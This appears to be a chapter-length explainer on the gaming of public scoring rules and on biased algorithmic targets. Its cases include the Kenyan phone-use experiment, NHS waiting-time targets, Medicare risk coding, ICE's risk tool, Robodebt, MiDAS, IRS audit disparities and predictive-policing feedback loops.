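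Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% on average, but that of the robust rules by only about 8%. This suggests that an agency can publish its whole formula with a moderate loss of performance if it plans for how people will respond.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of the study, give more detail on the income rule in an online appendix. Outgoing calls were about 14 times as costly to change as outgoing texts. The robust rule accordingly cut the weight on outgoing texts by about four fifths and the weight on outgoing calls by only a fifth. The researchers used their estimated costs to predict the typical error in the payments:

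| Rule for guessing income | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Robust, using costs from a survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |
| Robust, using costs from the experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |

The robust rules are almost as accurate as the standard one when the formula is secret, and clearly more accurate when it is public. The survey, which only asked people how they would respond to rewards, provided most of the benefit for the rule that predicted income. It provided none for the rule that predicted intelligence, but disclosure hardly affected that rule.

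The experiment is a limited guide for public agencies. The rewards were small compared with a year of benefits. In the 2020 analysis, phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income, so the rule had less accuracy to lose than a better one would. Participants also had no help from officials in cheating, while some people in Colombia apparently did.

### Should agencies keep the rules secret?

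Many agencies hide their scoring rules to prevent gaming. The US Internal Revenue Service uses a score to help choose which tax returns to audit, and keeps the formula and individual taxpayers' scores secret. Judges have accepted the argument that taxpayers who knew their scores could learn how to avoid an audit. US freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold law-enforcement techniques if disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law.

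Secrecy arguably matters more for scoring systems than for human officials. An interviewer may notice that every applicant has started wearing a suit and start ignoring suits, but a fixed formula will keep adding points for them. One formula may also make thousands of decisions, so a trick that works once will work many times.

Secrecy has practical weaknesses, however. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people estimating an unpublished rule from data. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In the grant example, a secret rule could make gaming even more expensive for group B while group A pays an adviser.

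Agencies can also keep a rule secret and retrain it whenever people learn to beat it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated retraining, assuming that people respond fully to each new rule. Gaming increased the standard rule's squared error from 0.27 to 3,961. The first retraining reduced it to 626 and the second to 8.4, but after 1,000 rounds it was still slightly above the 1.94 that the robust rule achieved from the start. The exact figures depend on the simulation's settings, but an agency that retrains once a year could make bad decisions for several years.

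Cofone and Strandburg, who are both legal scholars, argue that gaming is possible in far fewer cases than agencies claim. In their view, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if all of these conditions hold:

- The features are only loosely connected to what the agency really cares about.
- People can change the features that the agency discloses.
- The changes are worth their cost, including when people have to make several at once.
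- The changes improve the score without making the person more deserving.

DUO's rule for checking Dutch student grants illustrates these conditions. Students cannot change their age, and few would switch to a different type of education to avoid a check. Publishing those two inputs would have done little to help cheats, but it could have helped outsiders spot the discrimination sooner. Publishing the third input, distance from the parents' home, would have been riskier, because a student might register a false address further away.

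Cofone and Strandburg therefore recommend deciding separately whether to disclose each piece of information. An agency can usually publish its target, because people can't change what a model is trained to predict. The public could then object if a benefit agency was counting trivial slips as errors. Agencies can often publish their data sources and feature lists too, while keeping the weights secret. Some governments put such information in public registers.

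The field evidence supports part of this argument. In Kenya, gaming did the most damage when participants had the full formula and a calculator, which is much more than Cofone and Strandburg would usually ask an agency to disclose. In the television example, keeping the formula secret would not have helped, because people could tell from the question itself what mattered.

Colombia is harder to reconcile with their view. They expect false information to be a minor problem because agencies can check facts with third parties. But a poverty score often depends on what a household tells an official, and there may be no other record of who lives there or what they own. An agency that can't check those answers has a better case for keeping its formula secret, though it would also have to keep it from its own local staff.

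The four conditions don't fully answer one part of the tax authorities' argument. If the IRS revealed which kinds of taxpayer it rarely audits, those taxpayers could cheat more without changing any of their features. Cofone and Strandburg accept that people can exploit patchy enforcement in this way. An agency can reduce the problem by also checking some low-scoring cases at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check.

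Agencies also have reasons to exaggerate the threat of gaming, because it justifies secrecy, which can hide a biased rule or a weak proxy. Weak proxies are the easiest to game, but Cofone and Strandburg point out that an agency can often find a stronger one. An employer who judges programmers by the computer magazines they subscribe to has good reason to keep that secret. If the employer used grades from programming courses instead, it could publish the rule, because applicants would have to learn to program to raise their scores.

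## What happens when agencies and contractors are judged by numbers?

Organisations, like applicants and claimants, can distort the scores used to judge them. Hospitals report their own waiting times, insurers report how ill their members are, and benefit agencies report how much fraud they have found. When money or jobs depend on these figures, the organisations have a reason to improve them in the easiest way.

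A figure can mislead even when nobody has cheated. Staff may game a target deliberately, work honestly towards a target that leaves out something important, or follow a calculation that is wrong or unlawful. Better auditing can catch altered records, but it won't help a patient whose care the target ignores or make an unlawful calculation lawful.

### Waiting times in England

In 2001 England's Department of Health began publishing star ratings for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. Each rating summed up about 50 measures, including a few key targets, and managers of trusts that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror". They set the reported results beside evidence of gaming from auditors, inspectors and doctors:

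| Target | Reported improvement | Documented gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spend no more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals cancelled operations and drafted in extra staff for the measurement period, or kept patients waiting in ambulances outside |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but the worst reached nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of trusts "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
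| Nobody waits more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody in England was waiting that long by March 2003 | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of 41 trusts |

Unlike England, the other UK countries did not use star ratings. In March 2003, 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland had waited more than 12 months, as had 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Comparing them with England suggests that pressure from the ratings changed something, but these figures alone cannot show whether hospitals treated people faster or kept their lists differently.

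Patients' accounts suggest that the improvement in A&E was partly real. In 2004/05, trusts reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. That was up from 69% two years earlier, a smaller improvement than trusts reported.

The ambulance records contain the clearest signs of deliberate gaming. If staff record times honestly, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as response times increase. Some trusts had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that someone had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to bring them within the limit.

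One major hospital had a target for seeing new eye patients quickly, and it did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. Incident forms recorded that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The multitask model predicts this pattern when managers reward only part of a job. The problem was the target itself, since the same harm could have happened even if every recorded waiting time was accurate.

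Other figures were unreliable for more ordinary reasons. Ambulance trusts started timing responses at different points, and the share of emergency calls they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Auditors who spot-checked hospital waiting times found reporting errors at 19 of the 41 trusts, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

Targets can also discourage good performance. If this year's result sets next year's target, managers have a reason to hold back, which is known as the "ratchet effect". Soviet factory directors learned to beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. A fixed target avoids this problem but gives organisations little reason to exceed it. Ambulance trusts tended to reach their 75% target and improve no further. Critics alleged that some had reached it by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which left rural patients waiting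 longer.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because no one systematically audited the data. They suggest the government had little wish to look for problems that might spoil its successes. But they do not recommend abandoning targets, since the alternatives also have failings. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, later judged that the system "worked in England" and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

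### How recorded illness raises an insurer's income

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. About 35 million of its members get their benefits through private insurers, in a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, whatever treatment the member needs. Paying the same amount for every member would reward insurers for avoiding sick people, so the government uses risk adjustment, which means it pays more for members who are likely to cost more.

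The calculation starts with the diagnosis codes that the insurer submits. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gives many diagnoses a weight based on how much they add to costs in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly. The weights for a member's diagnoses, age and sex add up to a raw risk score. CMS divides this by a factor that keeps the average score near 1, which is 1.067 for 2026, and then takes off 5.9% because insurers record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do:

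payment = base rate × (raw score / 1.067) × (1 − 0.059)

KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from a health policy research organisation, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His raw score is 1.034, so an insurer with a base rate of $12,000 receives $10,943 a year for him. The insurer reviews his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity. This adds 0.186 to his raw score and raises the payment by 18% to $12,911, although he is no sicker and may receive no extra treatment.

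Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for the procedures they perform, so doctors have little reason to list every condition. Insurers have a strong reason to look for more, so they search old records, sometimes with AI tools, and many offer members rewards for completing health questionnaires. KFF found that diagnoses added from record reviews raised the payment for one in six members.

Much of this is legal, and some of the extra diagnoses are correct. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, attributes the higher scores partly to more thorough recording and partly to fraud, but says the causes often cannot be separated. Even accurate extra codes raise payments above the intended level, because CMS calculates the weights from traditional Medicare's records, which contain fewer diagnoses. The government wants to cover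 expected costs but bases payments on recorded diagnoses, so the problem is partly a badly chosen target and partly deliberate gaming and fraud.

Medical tests help show how far recorded diagnoses differ from real illness. MedPAC describes a study of medical records and laboratory data that found obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, after adjusting for age and sex. But another study found that in the data used for payment, insurers reported obesity 96% more often and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often. Diabetes was an exception, as tests showed it was more common among Medicare Advantage members.

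MedPAC estimates that in 2026 the government will pay $76 billion, or 14%, more for Medicare Advantage members than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. It attributes only $22 billion of this to heavier coding. MedPAC projects that members' risk scores will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The 5.9% reduction offsets only part of that, leaving the scores about 4% too high.

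A further $57 billion comes from "favourable selection", which means that people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join. This happens before the insurer does anything to their records, so not all of the $76 billion results from gaming. (Without either effect, payments would be about $3 billion lower than in traditional Medicare.) Much of the money pays for extras that members value, such as dental care, so it is not all profit. Higher premiums for everyone in Medicare cover some of the cost.

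Insurers and their allies reject these estimates. Buck (2026), in the memo *MedPAC* for the pro-industry Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS staff that put the excess from coding at 1.5% to 2%, compared with an earlier MedPAC figure of 10%. KFF explains that the two figures describe different payment formulas. The CMS staff estimated what the excess would have been in 2022 under a new formula, which CMS phased in from 2024, while MedPAC's 10% described the old one. MedPAC's figure for the new formula in 2026 is 4%. Coding tends to grow over time, so the remaining gap between this figure and the CMS staff's estimate is not surprising.

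The industry's criticism of the selection estimate is harder to settle. Healthcare Leadership Council's *HLC Statement* (2026) accepts that MedPAC has made its coding estimate more accurate, but says the adjustment for selection creates a false impression of overpayment. MedPAC cannot observe what members would have cost in traditional Medicare, so it has to infer this, largely from people who switched. MedPAC says other research supports its results. Its coding estimate also relies on the assumption that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally healthy on average in traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage.

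CMS has responded to the coding problem by giving less weight to the features that are easiest to change, as the strategy-robust rule did in the Kenyan experiment. Its new formula drops some diagnoses that insurers reported unusually often, such as angina. CMS also now pays the same for diabetes with or without complications, because insurers had been reporting the complicated kinds far more often. MedPAC credits the new formula with much of the fall in its estimate of total excess payments, from 20% for 2025 to 14% for 2026.

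From 2027 CMS will also ignore diagnoses that insurers find in record reviews but cannot link to a medical appointment. KFF warns that insurers may respond by trying harder to find a link. The flat 5.9% reduction treats all insurers alike, so those that code modestly lose money while the heaviest coders keep much of their gain. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding fell short of the reduction, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

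### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone for deportation, an officer often has to decide whether to detain the person until a hearing. In 2013 ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that rates how likely people are to flee and how dangerous they are. It could recommend detention, release, or release on bond (a payment the person loses if they don't turn up), or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE appears to have removed the bond recommendation in about 2015.

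On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the tool's release recommendation as well. Hausman (2025) reports in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that ICE also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

The Department of Homeland Security told journalists that the change brought the tool into line with an executive order against "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. An ICE spokesman noted that officers could still override the tool. Hausman found that they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, although they had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release. By comparing decisions shortly before and after the change, he estimated that it cut a person's chance of release from about 10% to about 5%. Gradual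 changes in whom ICE arrested are unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

ICE deliberately changed the link between the score and the action. A person with a low risk score could now get the same recommendation as a person with a high one, while the decision still appeared to rest on an assessment of risk. This differs from the gaming in English hospitals because nobody at ICE had to falsify a record or try to earn a bonus. Hausman describes what ICE did as a policy change made through software, and suggests that agencies should make such changes openly.

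Two detained men sued in 2020, alleging that ICE's New York office had a secret policy of detaining almost everyone. Hausman, who gave evidence for them, calculated how often people the tool rated as low risk were granted release or bond. The rate was 47% before June 2017 (409 of 874) and 4% afterwards (12 of 322). ICE denied having such a policy and said that officers considered each case. It also said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. That might explain a low release rate overall, but it does less to explain the drop among people rated as low risk.

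In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, which is an interim order, after the plaintiffs showed that they were likely to win. The case settled in 2022, so the court never issued a final judgment on whether ICE had acted unlawfully in the years after it changed the tool. The settlement required the New York office to decide on each person's release individually, considering factors such as community ties and criminal record.

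In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court, saying that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). According to Newsday, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and ordered it to comply. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that the order extended outside monitoring until ICE complies.

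### Robodebt and the averaged income

The Australian government counted debts recovered from benefit claimants as savings and included those savings in its budget before anyone had established the debts. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. Claimants' entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax records did not show when in the year they had earned it, so the scheme divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights.

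Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman works for the first half of the year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit, a total of A$6,500, so she owes nothing.

Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of them:

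- Apparent entitlement per fortnight: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50
- Apparent overpayment per fortnight: 500 − 50 = A$450
- False debt for the 13 fortnights on benefit: 13 × 450 = A$5,850

The calculation works for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. Casual workers, students with holiday jobs and people who had just lost a job were at risk of being assigned debts they did not owe. The agency expected them to disprove these debts, often with payslips several years old.

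In November 2019 the government accepted in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was invalid. A class action followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to repay the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation.

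In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal sent to cabinet did not mention the problem. After the inquiry uncovered this evidence, the claimants' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

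Robodebt's central fault was a legal and arithmetical error, which would have been just as wrong without a savings target. But the target gave officials a reason not to look for the error, because false debts counted towards the target just as real ones did. The commission's evidence about the early legal warnings also makes it hard to treat the whole affair as an innocent mistake.

### MiDAS and the automated finding of fraud

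Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated fraud accusations with a system called MiDAS, introduced in 2013. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that over two years the system accused more than 40,000 people of fraud without any human involvement. The state demanded its money back plus a 400% penalty, so a person accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 faced a bill of $10,000. More than a thousand people went bankrupt, and others lost the chance of a home or a job because of damaged credit records.

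Claimants who sued the agency described a calculation much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages for each quarter, and MiDAS could spread them over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including weeks when they truthfully reported no earnings.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its accusations were wrong, comes from the agency's first review. That review covered 22,427 automated findings, so the figure does not apply to everyone accused. A fuller review in 2017 found errors in 85% of 40,195 automated findings and in 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Human involvement was associated with a much lower error rate, but it did not guarantee a fair decision.

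These percentages are false discovery rates for fraud, and some of the wrongly accused may still have received too much money by mistake. Gilman notes that MiDAS did not distinguish between fraud and innocent mistakes, which was a basic flaw in its target. A mismatch between two records can justify a check but cannot show that a person meant to deceive.

Gilman also describes technical faults, including incomplete data and inaccurate calculations. The computer-generated notices are the strongest sign of something worse than technical faults, since she says their design led people to admit to fraud inadvertently. Each fraud finding brought in a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, so the state stood to gain from false accusations as well as true ones, at least until people appealed or sued.

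Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state if it deprived them of property without a fair process. Later that year the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

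## How can a system that never sees race or sex still harm one group more?

The Dutch rule for checking student grants had no field for ethnicity, yet it gave higher scores to students with a non-European migration background. Hiding a trait from a system doesn't remove its influence, because the trait has already affected the data. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that algorithms can reproduce the prejudices of earlier decision-makers, reflect wider biases in society, or find useful patterns that are really patterns of exclusion.

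### Biased labels and missing records

A model learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, even when they are wrong. If officials used to refuse one group's claims too readily, a model that copies their decisions will still do well in a standard accuracy test, because the test compares its predictions with those same decisions. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls such records "tainted examples".

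Labels can also mislead even when no official was prejudiced. The IRS tries to keep its "no-change rate" low, meaning the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. But *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the IRS also counts an audit as a change when the taxpayer never replies to its letters. According to the IRS's own research, Black taxpayers are less likely to reply.

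Suppose the IRS audits two groups of taxpayers, and 40% of each group owe more tax. Among those who owe nothing more, half of the first group and a quarter of the second fail to reply. The IRS will record a change for everyone who owes more or doesn't reply, which is 70% of the first group and 55% of the second, although the two groups are equally compliant. The division that runs these audits uses past results to plan new ones, so GAO warned that it could select the kinds of people who don't reply instead of people who owe tax.

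Missing data can have a similar effect. A phone app that detects potholes as people drive will collect the fewest reports in areas where few people own smartphones, however bad the roads are. The IRS uses birth records to check whether taxpayers are entitled to claim a child, but these records often lack the father's Social Security number, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers. The IRS told its watchdog, TIGTA, that such gaps had probably raised the relative audit rate for Black taxpayers (*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025). The agency has since filled in many of the missing numbers, but mostly for mothers.

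### Why deleting the trait changes so little

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claimants, half of whom belong to group X. Its records show errors in 10% of claims from X and 5% of other claims. The claimants live in two districts of equal size, and X makes up 90% of the East and 10% of the West. The agency has enough staff to check half of all claims.

If the agency's model had access to group membership, it would flag everyone in X and nobody else, so the agency deletes that field and leaves only the district. The model now flags everyone in the East, because the recorded error rate is 9.5% there and 5.5% in the West. That includes 90% of X and 10% of the other claimants. Members of X are nine times as likely to be checked as other claimants, although their recorded error rate is only twice as high.

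The agency could delete the district too, but other features, such as surname, type of job or distance from a parent's home, may reveal much the same information. If the remaining features together identify a group almost perfectly, a flexible model can treat the group almost as it would if the trait were an input. Deleting features until nothing reveals the group may also leave too little information to find errors.

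Deleting the protected trait also doesn't fix a biased label or a badly chosen target, because those problems lie in what the model predicts. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes a resulting legal paradox, in which an agency must ignore a protected trait to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

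A 2019 study of American health care showed how much the choice of what an algorithm predicts can matter. Health systems were using a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. For example, two patients might each need $10,000 of treatment a year, but one receives all of it while the other struggles to get appointments and receives $6,000 worth. If the hospital offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, a perfectly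 accurate cost model will leave out the second patient, who needs the help at least as much as the first.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would have raised this to 46.5%. A test of how well the algorithm predicted costs would have missed the problem, because patients did incur those costs. The researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and it reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

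### Who the IRS audits

The most detailed evidence on target choice in a public agency comes from American tax audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record race.

Elzayn and colleagues analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They inferred race from names and neighbourhoods, which gave them a lower and an upper estimate of the gap. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. They found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

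Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports people in low- and middle-income jobs. The credit is refundable, so if it is larger than the tax a person owes, the government pays the person the difference. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014, and the average credit was $2,122.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than others do, and the IRS audits people who claim it over four times as often as people who don't. In the study's main calculation, this difference in claiming accounts for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Another 70% to 73% arises because the IRS audited Black EITC claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Other methods of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%.

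A program called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. It works automatically and does not use race, so Elzayn and colleagues are confident that disparate treatment did not cause the gap among EITC claimants. (The program is not blind to sex, however. GAO found that some of its risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since 2001.)

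### Overclaimed credits or unpaid tax?

Government documents describe the program's purpose as finding people who claim refundable credits they don't qualify for, which is narrower than finding people who pay too little tax. Suppose Ann wrongly claims a child and receives $5,000 in credits. Bob hides most of his business income, which saves him $20,000 in tax and also makes him look poor enough for a $2,000 credit. The IRS will audit Ann first if it ranks people by overclaimed credits, but Bob first if it ranks them by total underreported tax, because he owes $22,000.

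The rates of the two kinds of error differ by race. The IRS audits some returns at random for research and checks them almost line by line. In these audits, about 27% of Black EITC claimants had claimed a child or other dependant they were not entitled to, compared with 16% of other claimants. The eligibility rules probably contribute. A child must usually live with the taxpayer for more than half the year, and people often can't claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child. Black Americans are less likely to be married, so these rules may disqualify their claims more often. By contrast, Black claimants were about half as likely as others to be among the people hiding the most business income.

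Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate different targets. They pooled nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014, took the returns that claimed the EITC, and asked which ones each target would select. The table gives their lower estimates of the gap, with the total number of EITC audits held at its actual level:

| How the IRS selects EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
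|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total of underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The "actual" rows show what the IRS could do if it knew every error in advance. The "predicted" rows use a model trained on largely the same information the IRS has. Changing the target from credits to total tax reverses the gap in both cases.

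The IRS's formula is secret, so this simulation is indirect evidence about why the real gap arose. But the model that predicts credit overclaims produces almost the same gap as the IRS's own selection, and the IRS's choices closely follow that model's predictions. This makes a strong case that the prediction target is a major cause of the gap.

The gap has causes besides the target. If the IRS had perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, but the actual gap was 1.96. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that prediction errors explain some of the difference, including errors in the IRS's score for wrongly claimed children. The missing records about fathers may contribute to those errors.

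### What a different target would cost

An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The IRS checks most EITC claims by post and asks for documents on one or two points, but checking business accounts takes more time and expertise. Targeting total tax would raise the share of audited EITC returns that have substantial business income from 3% to 93%, making the average EITC audit about ten times as expensive.

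It would also find more unpaid tax. Returns selected for their predicted total underreporting averaged $10,164 in underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those selected for predicted credit overclaims. That is about $4,200 more per audit, for roughly $300 in extra cost. The real gain could be smaller, because the simulation ignores successful appeals and debts the IRS never collects.

With a fixed number of trained auditors, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants in the short term. It could instead keep the share of audits that go to business returns the same, and use the new target to choose which returns to audit within each type. This would still reduce the racial gap, but by less.

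The IRS had reasons for its original target. Estimates suggest about a quarter of EITC spending goes on improper payments, and the government lists the credit as a high-priority programme for reducing them. The high audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the credit's funding in return for tougher enforcement. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritise overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

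The target also affects who is harmed by a mistake. The IRS usually freezes the refund during an EITC audit, and a claimant who doesn't reply in time generally loses the credit. For a low-paid worker, even an audit that ends well can leave the family waiting months for money it was counting on.

### How the IRS responded

An early version of the study appeared in January 2023. The IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told a senator that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings and was investigating the causes. In September 2023 the IRS (2023) promised to substantially reduce audits by mail focused on the EITC and certain other credits.

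The IRS kept that promise. TIGTA reports that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. It moved staff to other audits and introduced a new scoring model. The IRS also planned two pilots of machine-learning models, one to find ineligible claims and the other to find false business expenses. The second pilot, which began in August 2024, tests the study's suggestion that the IRS should look at more complex returns.

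Many EITC claimants file early in the tax season, and those who file late tend to be different. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS used to take a fixed number of cases from this changing pool of returns. In another change, it now adjusts the number as the pool shifts to find the most productive cases.

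With fewer audits, fewer people of every race are wrongly audited, but selection doesn't necessarily become more even. If the IRS had cut all EITC audits by 53% from their 2014 level without changing how it chose them, the audit rate would have fallen from 3.00% to about 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to about 0.49% for other claimants. The gap in percentage points would have more than halved, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

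TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity and had no results yet from its new methods. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year, but by then the Trump administration had closed the Treasury Equity Hub, a team that studied how the department's policies affected different groups. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) said the president's order against diversity programmes had probably stalled work on the disparity.

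The IRS has also lost staff it would need for complicated audits. Its audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year as it shed thousands of auditors and other employees, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (September 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. Because this pattern is about income, it does not show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

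### Patrols that follow their own records

A feedback loop can preserve or enlarge a disparity even after its original cause is gone. Suppose two areas, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Past patrols spent more time in North, so police records list 60 crimes there and 40 in South. The police have ten patrols, and each discovers ten crimes a month wherever it goes.

If the police divide patrols in proportion to past records, they will send six to North and four to South. The patrols will find another 60 crimes in North and 40 in South, bringing the totals to 120 and 80. North still has 60% of recorded crime, so the police seem to have been right, and they will never learn from these records that the two areas have equal crime.

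If the police instead send every patrol to the area with the most recorded crime, North's total will rise to 160 after one month and 260 after two, while South's will stay at 40 because no patrols are there to discover crime. North's share of recorded crime will rise from 60% to 80% and then 87%.

A small real difference in crime can also grow in the records. Suppose patrols in North discover 11 crimes each instead of ten, and the police go back to dividing patrols in proportion to records. North has about 52% of the crime, but its share of the records will gradually approach 100%.

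In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) use a mathematical model of this kind to prove why such loops occur. They also show that crimes reported by the public weaken the loop but can't remove it. In the last example, suppose residents also report 55 crimes a month in North and 50 in South. North's share of the records will then settle at about 55%, much lower than 100% but still above the true 52%.

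They propose changing the data that go into the system and leaving its formula alone. In the original example, a simple version would be to count crimes per patrol. North's 60 crimes from six patrols and South's 40 from four both come to ten per patrol, so the police would see that the areas are equal.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac used police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, to simulate PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will happen. In the simulation, the program sent police mainly to areas already heavily represented in the records, although estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) explains that the program marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots, and that new arrests there would then become training data. It also describes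 a similar loop in hiring, where a model trained on past hires favours the kinds of people the company already employs.

Evidence from real patrols is less clear. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared an algorithm's patrol maps with maps drawn by crime analysts. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the researchers had helped to found PredPol, but random assignment makes the comparison stronger than a simulation. The result does not show that the patrols were unbiased, because the analysts also relied on police records and may have shared the algorithm's biases.

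### Could the groups really differ?

Unequal selection rates do not prove that a system is biased. If 6% of one group's claims and 3% of another's are seriously wrong, a perfect system would select the first group at twice the rate. An agency can argue that a disparity reflects a real difference in base rates, but testing this requires evidence about those rates that doesn't depend on whom the agency chose to check.

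Obermeyer and colleagues had such evidence because they could measure illness separately from cost. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, so different rates of illness in the two groups could not explain their result. If the score had measured need equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally sick.

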